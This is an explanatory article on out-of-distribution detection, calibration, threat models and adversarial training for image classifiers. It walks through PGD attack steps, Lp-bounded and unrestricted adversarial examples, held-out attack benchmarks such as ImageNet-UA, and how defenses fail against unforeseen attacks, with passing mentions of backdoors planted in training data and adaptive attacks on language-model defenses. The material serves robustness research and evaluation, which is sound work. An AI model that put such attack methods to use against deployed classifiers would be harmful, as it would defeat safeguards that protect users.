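# Threat models and out-of-distribution detection: must robustness name its dangers in advance?

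## Training distributions, unfamiliar inputs and the two approaches

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and a machine-learning classifier learns to do this from labeled examples. If a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives a photograph of an airplane, the right answer is "neither", but it can only answer "cat" or "dog", and it may give one of those answers with near certainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can happen because an airplane may contain whatever features separate cats from dogs, even though it looks nothing like either animal.

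Deployed systems face more serious versions of the same problem. A hospital buys a new scanner, a car drives into fog, or a fraudster edits a transaction until the fraud filter passes it. Designers can list such dangers in advance, then train and test the model against each. Alternatively, they can have the model or a separate detector flag any unfamiliar input, including kinds nobody predicted, so that the system can withhold its answer. Is the list necessary, or is detecting unfamiliar inputs enough?

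### From scores to confidence

A neural-network classifier first computes one number for each class, called a logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. With two classes the formula is

p(cat) = exp(cat logit) / [exp(cat logit) + exp(dog logit)]

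Logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier's confidence is the probability of its top answer, here 0.95.

The formula shows why the airplane is a problem. The probabilities must add up to one over the listed classes, which leaves no share for "something else". Softmax also ignores the level of the logits and uses only the differences between them, so logits of −5 and −8 give the same 0.95 as logits of 4 and 1. An input that fits both classes badly, but fits "cat" a little less badly, can therefore get the same probabilities as a clear photograph of a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

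Whether a confidence of 0.95 deserves belief is a question of calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(the answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

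Researchers usually measure how poorly calibrated a model is with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.65 and are right 60% of the time, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05 and the ECE is 0.075.

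Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of their day were overconfident, and that a very simple fix called temperature scaling often worked. It divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, and the designer picks that constant using held-out labeled data. This changes the classifier's confidence but not its top answer.

### Why calibration does not carry over

The P in the definition of calibration is a probability over a particular source of inputs. Guo and colleagues state that they assume training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier is perfectly calibrated on photographs of cats and dogs, and an engineer changes it to answer "dog, 99%" for every airplane. It is still perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs, because its answers on them haven't changed. Calibration on one source of inputs therefore doesn't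 constrain how a classifier answers on others.

Calibration might still carry over in practice. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested this by applying 80 distortions (16 types, such as blur, at five strengths each) to the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Temperature scaling lowered the median ECE across the distorted sets from 0.127 to 0.049. But even with temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.18 or more on the worst quarter of the sets, and it grew with the strength of the distortion. In a separate test with handwritten digits, most of the methods compared were confidently wrong about images of a completely different kind.

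Distorted benchmark photographs are a rather artificial test. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used changes that occur in practice, including new mammography scanners and different staining of tissue slides. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single models, the best method was to add a few unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data. This improved calibration on the changed images, but on several tasks it worsened calibration on the familiar ones.

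Newer models vary in how well their calibration carries over to unfamiliar data. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way to train language models to report their confidence. The models were trained on mathematics problems, and the improvement in calibration carried over to two sets of science and trivia questions. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a much worse result for a probe that judges when a video-language model has seen enough to answer. The probe's expected calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on data like its training data, but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Fixing this required labeled examples from the new setting, which a designer does not have when that setting is unknown.

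### Inputs unlike the training data

The training distribution is the source of the training data, treated as a probability distribution. For the cat-or-dog classifier, it might be photographs that pet owners post online, with some photographs more likely to appear than others. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that this source would rarely or never produce, and all other inputs are in-distribution. "Rarely" has no natural cutoff, so one has to be chosen for any detector. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data OOD when their distribution differs in any way from that of the training data. A test set can meet this definition even if most of its images are ordinary, so a distribution shift does not establish that any particular image is OOD.

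Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution also depends on what it is compared with. Safety engineers write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show that this domain can differ from the training data. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain and a rare European sign is inside it. But if only a few training images contain the rare sign, the model may never learn it and can fail on it.

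Researchers usually divide distribution shift into two kinds. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a model trained on daytime images has to work at night. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), does not. The cause can be mundane. Hodge and colleagues mention a blurred camera and a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. Under semantic shift, a new class appears. The airplane is one example, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives another, in which a system with no bicycle category encounters a bicycle. The same paper treats the two shifts as separate axes, and an input can move along both, as a bicycle at night would.

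The distinction matters because the desirable response differs. Ideally, the model would still recognize pedestrians at night. No correct label is available for the bicycle, so the best the model can do is give none. But according to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), leading detectors of the time relied so heavily on changes in appearance that they could easily flag a known class merely because it looked different.

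An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. In the most studied version the attacker starts from an ordinary input x, say a photograph of a cat, and adds a change δ too small for a person to notice:

x′ = x + δ, with the size of δ at most ε, such that the model's answer for x′ differs from its answer for x

An adversarial example might be a picture of a cat, altered so that a classifier labels it "dog". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a widely used survey, classifies adversarial examples as covariate shift because the true class stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) does too, but sets them apart from other covariate shifts because of the malicious intent behind them. It also places them closer to the training data than any other shifted input, which is a problem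 for methods that try to detect attacks by how unusual they are.

The categories are not always clearly separate. Karunanayake and colleagues call the trailer in the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 in Florida a natural adversarial example. The car's vision system had mistaken the trailer's white side for bright sky. Nobody had altered the trailer to fool a car, so it was not an adversarial example by the definition above. An input can also be both intended to deceive and from a new class, as when criminals invent a type of fraud that no training record contains.

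### Abstaining, and measuring a detector

Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the input to a person or a safe fallback. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a diagnostic network that passes the case to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a car that relies more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network has low confidence. An OOD detector decides when to abstain by scoring how unfamiliar an input is and flagging it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is low confidence, but confidence can also be low because a familiar input is ambiguous. For example, a classifier may give 50% each to "cat" and "dog" for an ordinary photograph of both animals.

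Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and recall is the share of bad inputs that it flags. Here are invented counts for a detector that has scored 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and 100 of other things, from 0 (familiar) to 1 (unfamiliar).

| Flag if the score is above | Cats and dogs flagged (of 1,000) | False positive rate | Other things flagged (of 100) | Recall |
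|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 1% | 40 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5% | 80 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 30% | 95 | 95% |

The last row gives the false positive rate at 95% recall. To catch 95 of the 100 strange images, this detector has to reject 30% of the ordinary ones. A second common measure, AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives about 0.93, which makes the detector look much better than its 30% false positive rate does.

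The digit classifier's 91% confidence in random noise is absurd as a probability, but its confidence can still be useful for ranking inputs. Real digits mostly got higher confidence than noise, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for telling the two apart by confidence alone.

None of these numbers reflects how common unfamiliar inputs are. At the lowest threshold in the table, 95 of the 395 flagged images are unfamiliar, or about one in four. With only 10 unfamiliar images for every 1,000 ordinary ones, about one in 32 flagged images would be unfamiliar, though the recall, false positive rate and AUROC would be the same.

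A deployed detector also has to use one threshold for every input. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that benchmarks often reset the threshold for each set of unfamiliar images. They fixed the threshold of ODIN, a well-known detector, so that it flagged 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. ODIN then missed 4% of the unfamiliar images in one collection, 11% in a second, and 51% in a third, made up of photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was still 0.90.

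Published false positive rates can also be hard to compare because papers define the "positive" class differently. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some researchers use unfamiliar inputs, others use familiar ones, and some never say which. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes the false positive rate at 95%. Li and colleagues, like the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), treat familiar inputs as positive. Their "FPR@95" is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. That share is 20% in the table's middle row. The other convention gives 30%, but this measures something different and shouldn't be compared with the 20%.

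### The two positions

The case for naming dangers in advance starts with the fact that a system is always robust to something in particular. A designer who writes down a threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change) or a list of expected conditions makes a claim that others can test and refute. The model can also train on the worst cases in the list and learn the right answers. A self-driving car trained on fog, for example, can keep driving in it, while a detector would only make the car stop. Safety engineers already work this way, since their guarantees hold only within a stated operating domain. Unfamiliarity is too vague to replace the list, because every new photograph differs from the training data in countless ways and someone has to decide which ones matter. Li and colleagues found that the image features best at detecting one set of unfamiliar pictures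 did worse on others, so a designer who names no dangers still favors detecting some over others.

Those who would rather detect unfamiliarity reply that no list of threats is ever complete in an open world, and that attackers will look for whatever it omits. Hodge and colleagues observe that traditional safety assurance needs most of the relevant knowledge in advance, while an autonomous system's surroundings may be only partly specified, or unknown, at design time. The designer does have the training data, which show what is familiar. A detector built on them can treat a new class, a broken sensor and a new attack alike, because it only has to recognize that the input is unfamiliar. Even a system with a stated operating domain needs such a detector to show when it has left the domain and its guarantees no longer apply. Hendrycks and Gimpel provide some evidence that this is feasible, since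 plain classifiers tended to give unfamiliar examples lower confidence without having been trained on any. A false alarm usually causes a delay or takes a few minutes of a person's time, while a confident mistake in a car or a clinic can kill someone.

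## What a threat model specifies and why researchers ask for one

A threat model specifies the attacks a system is meant to withstand, usually by describing the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Researchers ask for one because a claim that a classifier is "robust to tampering" is too vague to test. It could mean that changing one pixel never fools the classifier, or that no tampering ever does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, since it defines the conditions under which the defense should hold and what the defense guarantees.

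### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer and targeted if they want a particular one. Sometimes only one kind of mistake is worth defending against. For example, the author of a malicious program wants a malware filter to pass it as harmless, and the filter's designer may not care whether someone can also get a harmless program flagged.

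A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). A black-box attacker can't look inside, but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. This assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, dates from 1883 and is central to cryptography. The defender can still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, as long as it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. For example, a defense can use new random noise for each input, but it shouldn't rely on adding the same random vector to every output, because an attacker can recover that vector by comparing the output they see with the one they expected.

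Capabilities need a limit because an attacker who can do anything always wins. They could rewrite the model's parameters, or swap the photograph of a cat for one of a dog. In the usual image case, the limit is ε, the largest allowed size of the change δ that turns an ordinary image x into x′. "Size" normally means an L_p norm. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to the individual pixels, then for any p of 1 or more

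‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p), and the attacker must keep ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

In words, the versions that matter here are:

- L∞, the largest change to any one pixel. Every pixel may change, but none by more than ε.
- L2, ordinary straight-line distance. Square the changes, add them up and take the square root.
- L1, the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L0, the number of pixels changed, no matter by how much. (It doesn't follow from the formula and isn't strictly a norm, but researchers use it as one.)

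Here is how they compare for two changes to a gray image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter by 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One pixel brighter by 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 |

With an L2 limit of 150, the attacker may brighten the whole image but may not add the bright dot, while an L1 limit of 200 allows the dot but not the brightening. A designer who claims robustness under one norm therefore claims little about robustness under the others.

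Small limits are convenient because a slightly altered cat is still a cat, so researchers can generate as many test images as they like without asking anyone to label them. The limit also turns robustness into a number. Let L(f(x′), y) be the model's loss, which is larger the worse its answer f(x′) fits the right label y. The worst-case loss is

the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε

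A few hundred examples are enough to estimate an average, but computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers run an attack and use the worst input it finds. A weak attack misses the worst inputs and makes the defense look better than it is. Random testing can't replace an attack because it is likely to miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

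### The falsifiability argument

Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model even from researchers whose interest in robustness has nothing to do with security. Their argument goes like this:

1. A scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it.
2. Without a threat model, a claim that a defense works is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify.
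3. So anyone who proposes a defense should state a threat model.

Suppose a designer claims that a classifier is robust without saying which attacks count, and an attacker fools it by painting over half of a picture. If the designer can exclude such pictures afterward, and do the same with the next attack, no experiment can refute the claim. But if every attack counts, including tampering with the model's parameters, we know the claim is false without testing it.

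The first premise is hard to dispute for a research paper but weaker as advice about what to deploy. A bank may well benefit from a filter that stops strange transactions, even if nobody has stated exactly which ones. The premise also does little good unless critics try to refute the claims. They did so for image classifiers, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defenses from leading venues that later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. According to the same paper, public leaderboards with predefined attack settings made results comparable.

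Stated limits determine which attacks refute a defense's claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that claims to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack that stays within that limit refutes the claim. An attack that keeps to an L∞ limit of 0.1 instead may be useful research, but it doesn't refute the claim. Such limits are harder to write for language models, since changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and with it the right answer. *Position* (2025), a paper about attacks on these models, says the newer problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones.

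The second premise needs the word "often" because some claims that mention no attacker are falsifiable and not trivially false. One example is "this detector will flag at least 900 of these 1,000 airplane photographs". A defender of the premise could say that this claim implicitly specifies a threat model by naming the airplanes. But to test "this classifier will never label a bird as a bicycle", people only have to agree on what a bird is, not on where the picture came from or how anyone altered it.

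The argument establishes only that a designer has to state in advance what would count as a failure, and for which inputs, not that the designer has to list attacks. Even the L_p threat model lists no methods, since an attacker may find x′ by any procedure as long as x′ is within ε of x. Someone who would rather detect unfamiliar inputs can accept this and claim, for example, that the system will either answer correctly or abstain.

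### Do real attackers make small changes?

A threat model can set a precise limit on an attacker without describing any real one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defenses that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random ordinary input and may change it by at most ε in some L_p norm. Many of these papers presented their defenses as a matter of security, but few examined a real attacker at any length.

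The favorite example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognize it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker has no reason to be subtle. They could put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind also knocks signs over, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing stop signs anyway.

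A more realistic attacker is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The match has to stay watchable, but the viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate a cropped picture or a recording of someone's television. Pirates do make these changes, which far exceed the usual limits.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are able to submit. At one extreme, the attacker has to make an unnoticeable change to an image they didn't choose. At the other, they can submit anything, like a thief who can show a stolen phone whatever might unlock it. Attackers in between include pirates, who have to preserve some content, and spammers, who can write any email that delivers the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker needed an unnoticeable change and found none. L_p norms also measure noticeability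 badly, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the best defense then known for handwritten digits, a network trained on the worst changes found within an L∞ limit of 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that limit. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. These results don't refute the original claim, which covered only changes of up to 0.3, but they make it of little use to a website that wants to keep out prohibited pictures.

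In an even simpler attack, which they call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many published defenses make this attack easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary images. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about how much that matters, and the paper includes his dissent. He argued that security also depends on whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers turn up. In one comparison, a hardened model beat an undefended one only if the assumed attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time.

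Carlini and colleagues, with Goodfellow again among them, concede that L_p threat models are "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This argument is convincing for the pirate, who controls every pixel of the video and could make tiny changes, but less convincing for the stop sign, because a vandal can't set individual pixels in a car's camera. Both groups still want defenders to state a threat model. Gilmer and colleagues object to one that researchers chose for convenience and then presented as security.

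### A contest with no perturbation limit

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest that dropped the limit. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture of either. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest taking new photographs, rendering birds with 3D software or producing them with a generative model.

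A defender would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers would get its code and parameters. At least three human judges would look at each attacking picture, which would count only if they were all sure that it showed a bird and not a bicycle, or the reverse. The object would also have to be real, complete, unobstructed and at least half of the image. The defense would fail if the model gave the wrong label to a single such picture, but not if it abstained. To rule out models that abstain on everything, a model would also have to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures and get all of those answers right. The first defense to last 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

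Brown and colleagues calculated what fraction of all possible images the usual rules cover. They assumed images of 229 by 229 pixels and let each pixel take 32 of its 256 possible values, so the neighborhood of one image contains at most (1/8)^52,441 of all possible images. That fraction is a bit misleading, since nearly all possible images are noise and show neither a bird nor a bicycle.

The full contest seems never to have opened. It was supposed to begin once somebody had beaten the three fixed attacks in a warm-up. The leaderboard on GitHub's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* page lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% against all three when it could abstain on a fifth of the images. An ordinary network had scored 1.6% against one of them. According to a copy of the page at Ecosyste.ms, the organizers were verifying this entry and preparing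 the launch in April 2020. But a December 2025 record in Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* listing gives September 17, 2020 as the date of the last change to the code.

So nobody knows whether any defense would have lasted 90 days. We can't tell from the warm-up, because even a simple defense may beat fixed attacks. To show this, Brown and colleagues wrote a deliberately uninteresting defense that added random noise to each image and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1. It completely stopped two of the three attacks.

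The contest's rules were a threat model by the definition of Carlini and colleagues. The attacker's goal was a confident mistake between two named classes, their knowledge was complete, and they could submit any picture that the judges found unambiguous. Brown and colleagues themselves call the attackers' full access to the model "a realistic threat model". The rules did not specify a method of attack or a distance from an existing image.

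They also left out much of what an OOD detector is for. The judges would have rejected a photograph of an airplane, or random noise, so a model could have called either a bird with complete certainty and still won. The defender also faced no penalty for abstaining on a strange but unmistakable bird. In a car or a clinic, abstaining would do some harm, and an attacker might even want the model to abstain.

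### Attacks, harms and domains

A designer could name dangers in advance by specifying the attack, the harm or the domain of use. An L_p limit specifies the attack by bounding how much an attacker can change the input. Computers can then search for the worst case automatically, but the resulting claim of robustness doesn't cover larger changes.

Specifying the harm means naming an outcome that must not happen, however it comes about. The bird-or-bicycle contest took this approach, and so do classifiers that screen a language model's conversations against a written list of harms. The designer doesn't have to foresee the attacker's methods, but somebody has to be able to recognize the harm. In the contest, that took at least three people per picture.

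Specifying the domain means stating the conditions in which the system may operate, and regulators increasingly take this approach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. The system must operate within its operational design domain, drive at no more than 30 km/h, and check the domain's conditions before it starts, including, where relevant, whether anyone is in the car. Manufacturers choose test scenarios that fit the domain, and the authorities can add others from within it. In one test, the smallest road user that the system can detect must be placed in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or just past the bottom of a ramp.

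The same regulation also specifies a harm. The car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or stand in it. The rule is the same for a child, a fallen box and a prankster, so nobody has to list the reasons something might be in the way. The regulation also allows for false alarms by letting the car carry on if it only appears to have left its domain, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside.

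Aviation guidance is similar. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, wants evidence that an AI system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask where that domain's boundaries are, what the system should not be used for, and how operators will detect drifting data and unexpected behavior once it is in service.

Writing down a domain is much easier than testing all of it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the domain. A domain with ten conditions, such as altitude, rainfall and the angle of the sun, has ten billion combinations if each condition has ten levels. A camera image taken under any of them can still contain an object that nobody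 thought to list.

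## Adversarial training and the attacks it did not see

A designer who has written down a threat model can train a network on it. The standard method, adversarial training, shows the network the worst altered inputs that an attack can find within the stated limit, along with the correct labels. This clearly helps against the attacks it covers. If it also helped against other kinds of attack, a designer could protect against many dangers by naming only a few.

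### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for parameters, written θ, that make a network's average loss small. Adversarial training instead minimizes the worst-case loss defined earlier:

minimize over θ: the average, over training examples (x, y), of the largest L(f_θ(x′), y) for any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε

This is a min-max objective, because the defender minimizes what the attacker maximizes. The usual way to approximate the maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. With a photograph of a cat and an L∞ limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, one training step goes like this:

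1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to each pixel.
2. Run the network on the altered image and compute the gradient.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount, say 2 levels, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than 8 levels from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically ten times in all.
6. Compute the loss on the final image with the label "cat", and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it.

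Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 and the random start puts it at 103. If darkening it keeps raising the loss, the attack lowers it to 101, 99, 97, 95 and 93. The next step would take it to 91, outside the limit, so the projection puts it at 92. The network's parameters stay fixed during the attack and change only afterwards. When the same photograph comes up again, the attack starts over against the updated network. This takes a lot of computation, since ten attack steps add ten passes through the network for every image.

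### Where the protection ends

Within the threat model, the gains are large. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, tests its entries with standardized attacks because it is often unclear which of the field's more than 3,000 papers describe defenses that work. In early 2025, the strongest models classified roughly 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker could change every color value by up to 8/255 of its range, while an undefended network gets almost none right. But each RobustBench ranking covers only one kind of change to the image.

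Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on L2 changes of up to 0.5, with color values from 0 to 1. It classified 91% of unaltered images correctly, and 70% under the L2 attack. Its accuracy was 28% under an L∞ attack with a limit of 8/255, and 2% under StAdv, an attack that slightly warps the image. When an attacker could choose the best of four attacks for each image, accuracy was 1.2%.

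The min-max objective makes this unsurprising. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, which is 0.11 at a probability of 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Training therefore pushes the network toward near-certainty in "cat" at every point within ε of the photograph, right up to the edge. Images beyond the edge don't enter the calculation at all, unless they happen to be close to some other training image. One network might go on answering "cat" there and another might answer "dog" with 99% confidence, and if they agree inside the limit, their training losses are the same. A system that abstains when its confidence is low wouldn't catch the second network's mistake. (Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which a later section covers, changes the objective for this reason.)

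In practice, protection usually fades gradually as attacks exceed the limit used in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained a network against L∞ attacks of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 47% under attacks at that limit and 28% at 12/255.

The difference between norms also helps explain why the L2-trained network did so badly under the L∞ attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and changing each by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. The L∞ attack can therefore go far outside the region on which the L2-trained network was trained.

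*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that adversarial training can make a classifier more robust to altered inputs without revealing a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data.

### ImageNet-UA: a test with held-out attacks

A designer can't learn what to train on instead from one network's failure against warping. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a broader test, ImageNet-UA, based on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Defenders could train on L∞ and L2 changes, and the test used six other attacks.

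Four of the six attacks were new, and the other two were an L1 attack and Elastic, which warps the image. Of the new attacks, JPEG alters an image in its compressed form, Gabor covers it with patterned noise, and Fog and Snow add weather optimized to fool the classifier. Snow, for instance, uses gradients to adjust the snowflakes until the classifier makes a mistake, and light snow chosen this way did more damage than heavy random snowfall.

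The researchers trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks at a chosen strength. They drew the size of the change to each training image at random between zero and the limit, which improved performance against smaller changes. They used ten attack steps for most training and 200 for testing.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks, since a mild fog and a severe warp are not equally difficult. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each network with networks that had trained on the attack in question. For an attack A, at six sizes of change, the score is

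UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies achieved by training on A)

A score of 100 means the network does as well against attack A as if it had trained on it. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six held-out attacks. The attack sizes had to cover a wide range because an L2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic when the warps were small but failed when they were larger.

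Ordinary training gave an mUAR of 14.0. The best L∞ training raised it to 42.3 and the best L2 training to 50.7, about half of what training on the held-out attacks would have achieved. The best L2 training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 87% to 77%. L2 training helped against every held-out attack except Fog, even though snow and warping don't resemble small L2 changes.

Training against stronger L∞ attacks could make a network less robust to other attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ limit in training from 4 to 16 brightness levels, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the mUAR fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Someone who tested only with L∞ attacks would have picked the network that did worse, on average, against the others.

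### The later version, with eighteen new attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rebuilt the test for a new version of the paper, which has the same title and covers models released as late as 2023. The new test has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Eight form the main test, and defenders may use the other eleven to tune their methods. In the Wood attack, the attacker lays a pattern of rings like wood grain over the image and adjusts it with PGD. Another attack covers the image with colored polygons, and a third shifts its color channels in horizontal bands.

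To check that the pictures remained recognizable, the researchers showed them to people, who chose the right label for 91% of the attacked images and 95% of the unaltered ones. Optimization again made a large difference. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left the model's accuracy at 74%, while a gradient-based search cut it to 7%.

The new measure, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight main attacks at medium strength. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 1.6%. L∞ training raised this to 10.0%, and L2 training, which again did better, raised it to 13.9%. These scores are low, given that people can still recognize the images. Several other changes in training also helped.

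| Change in training | Test images | UA2 before | UA2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, to L∞ training | CIFAR-10 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| Replace L∞ training with noise that a second network learns to generate, aimed at several L_p attacks | CIFAR-10 | 39.8% | 51.1% |
| Limit changes by estimated visual difference instead of L2 | 100 ImageNet classes | 25.0% | 26.2% |
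| Add a penalty on unstable features to the previous method | 100 ImageNet classes | 26.2% | 29.5% |

The learned noise has the largest gain in the table, but its baseline is rather weak. An L2-trained CIFAR-10 network scores 45.8% elsewhere in the paper, and using it as the baseline would cut the gain to about five points. An L∞-trained network scored 51.5% after training on a set a thousand times larger, made with an image generator. It was also 92% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 89% for the learned noise.

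DINOv2, a large network that learned from a huge collection of images without any adversarial training, had the best ImageNet score, 27.7%. That score may overstate how robust a network can be without training against named attacks, because all the attacks in the test rely on PGD, which can badly overestimate DINOv2's robustness. Under an L∞ limit of 4/255, DINOv2's accuracy was 15% against PGD and 0% against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. An L∞-trained ResNet-50 lost only about five points in the same comparison, so DINOv2's lead may partly reflect PGD's failure to find attacks that work on it.

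An average also overstates robustness, because an attacker doesn't have to use all eight attacks equally. DINOv2 scored 46% against the polygons and 14% against snow. Another large network, ConvNeXt-V2-large, scored 39% against warping and 0% against the JPEG attack.

### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious response is to train on more attacks. A designer can train on whichever attack raises the loss most for each image, average the loss over all the attacks, or pick one attack at random for each batch of images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR-10 with L2, L∞, warping and recoloring attacks. In the fourth column, the attacker uses whichever of the four attacks works on each image.

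| How the network trains on the four attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the worst attack for each image | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attack for each image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 |
| Average over all attacks | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 |

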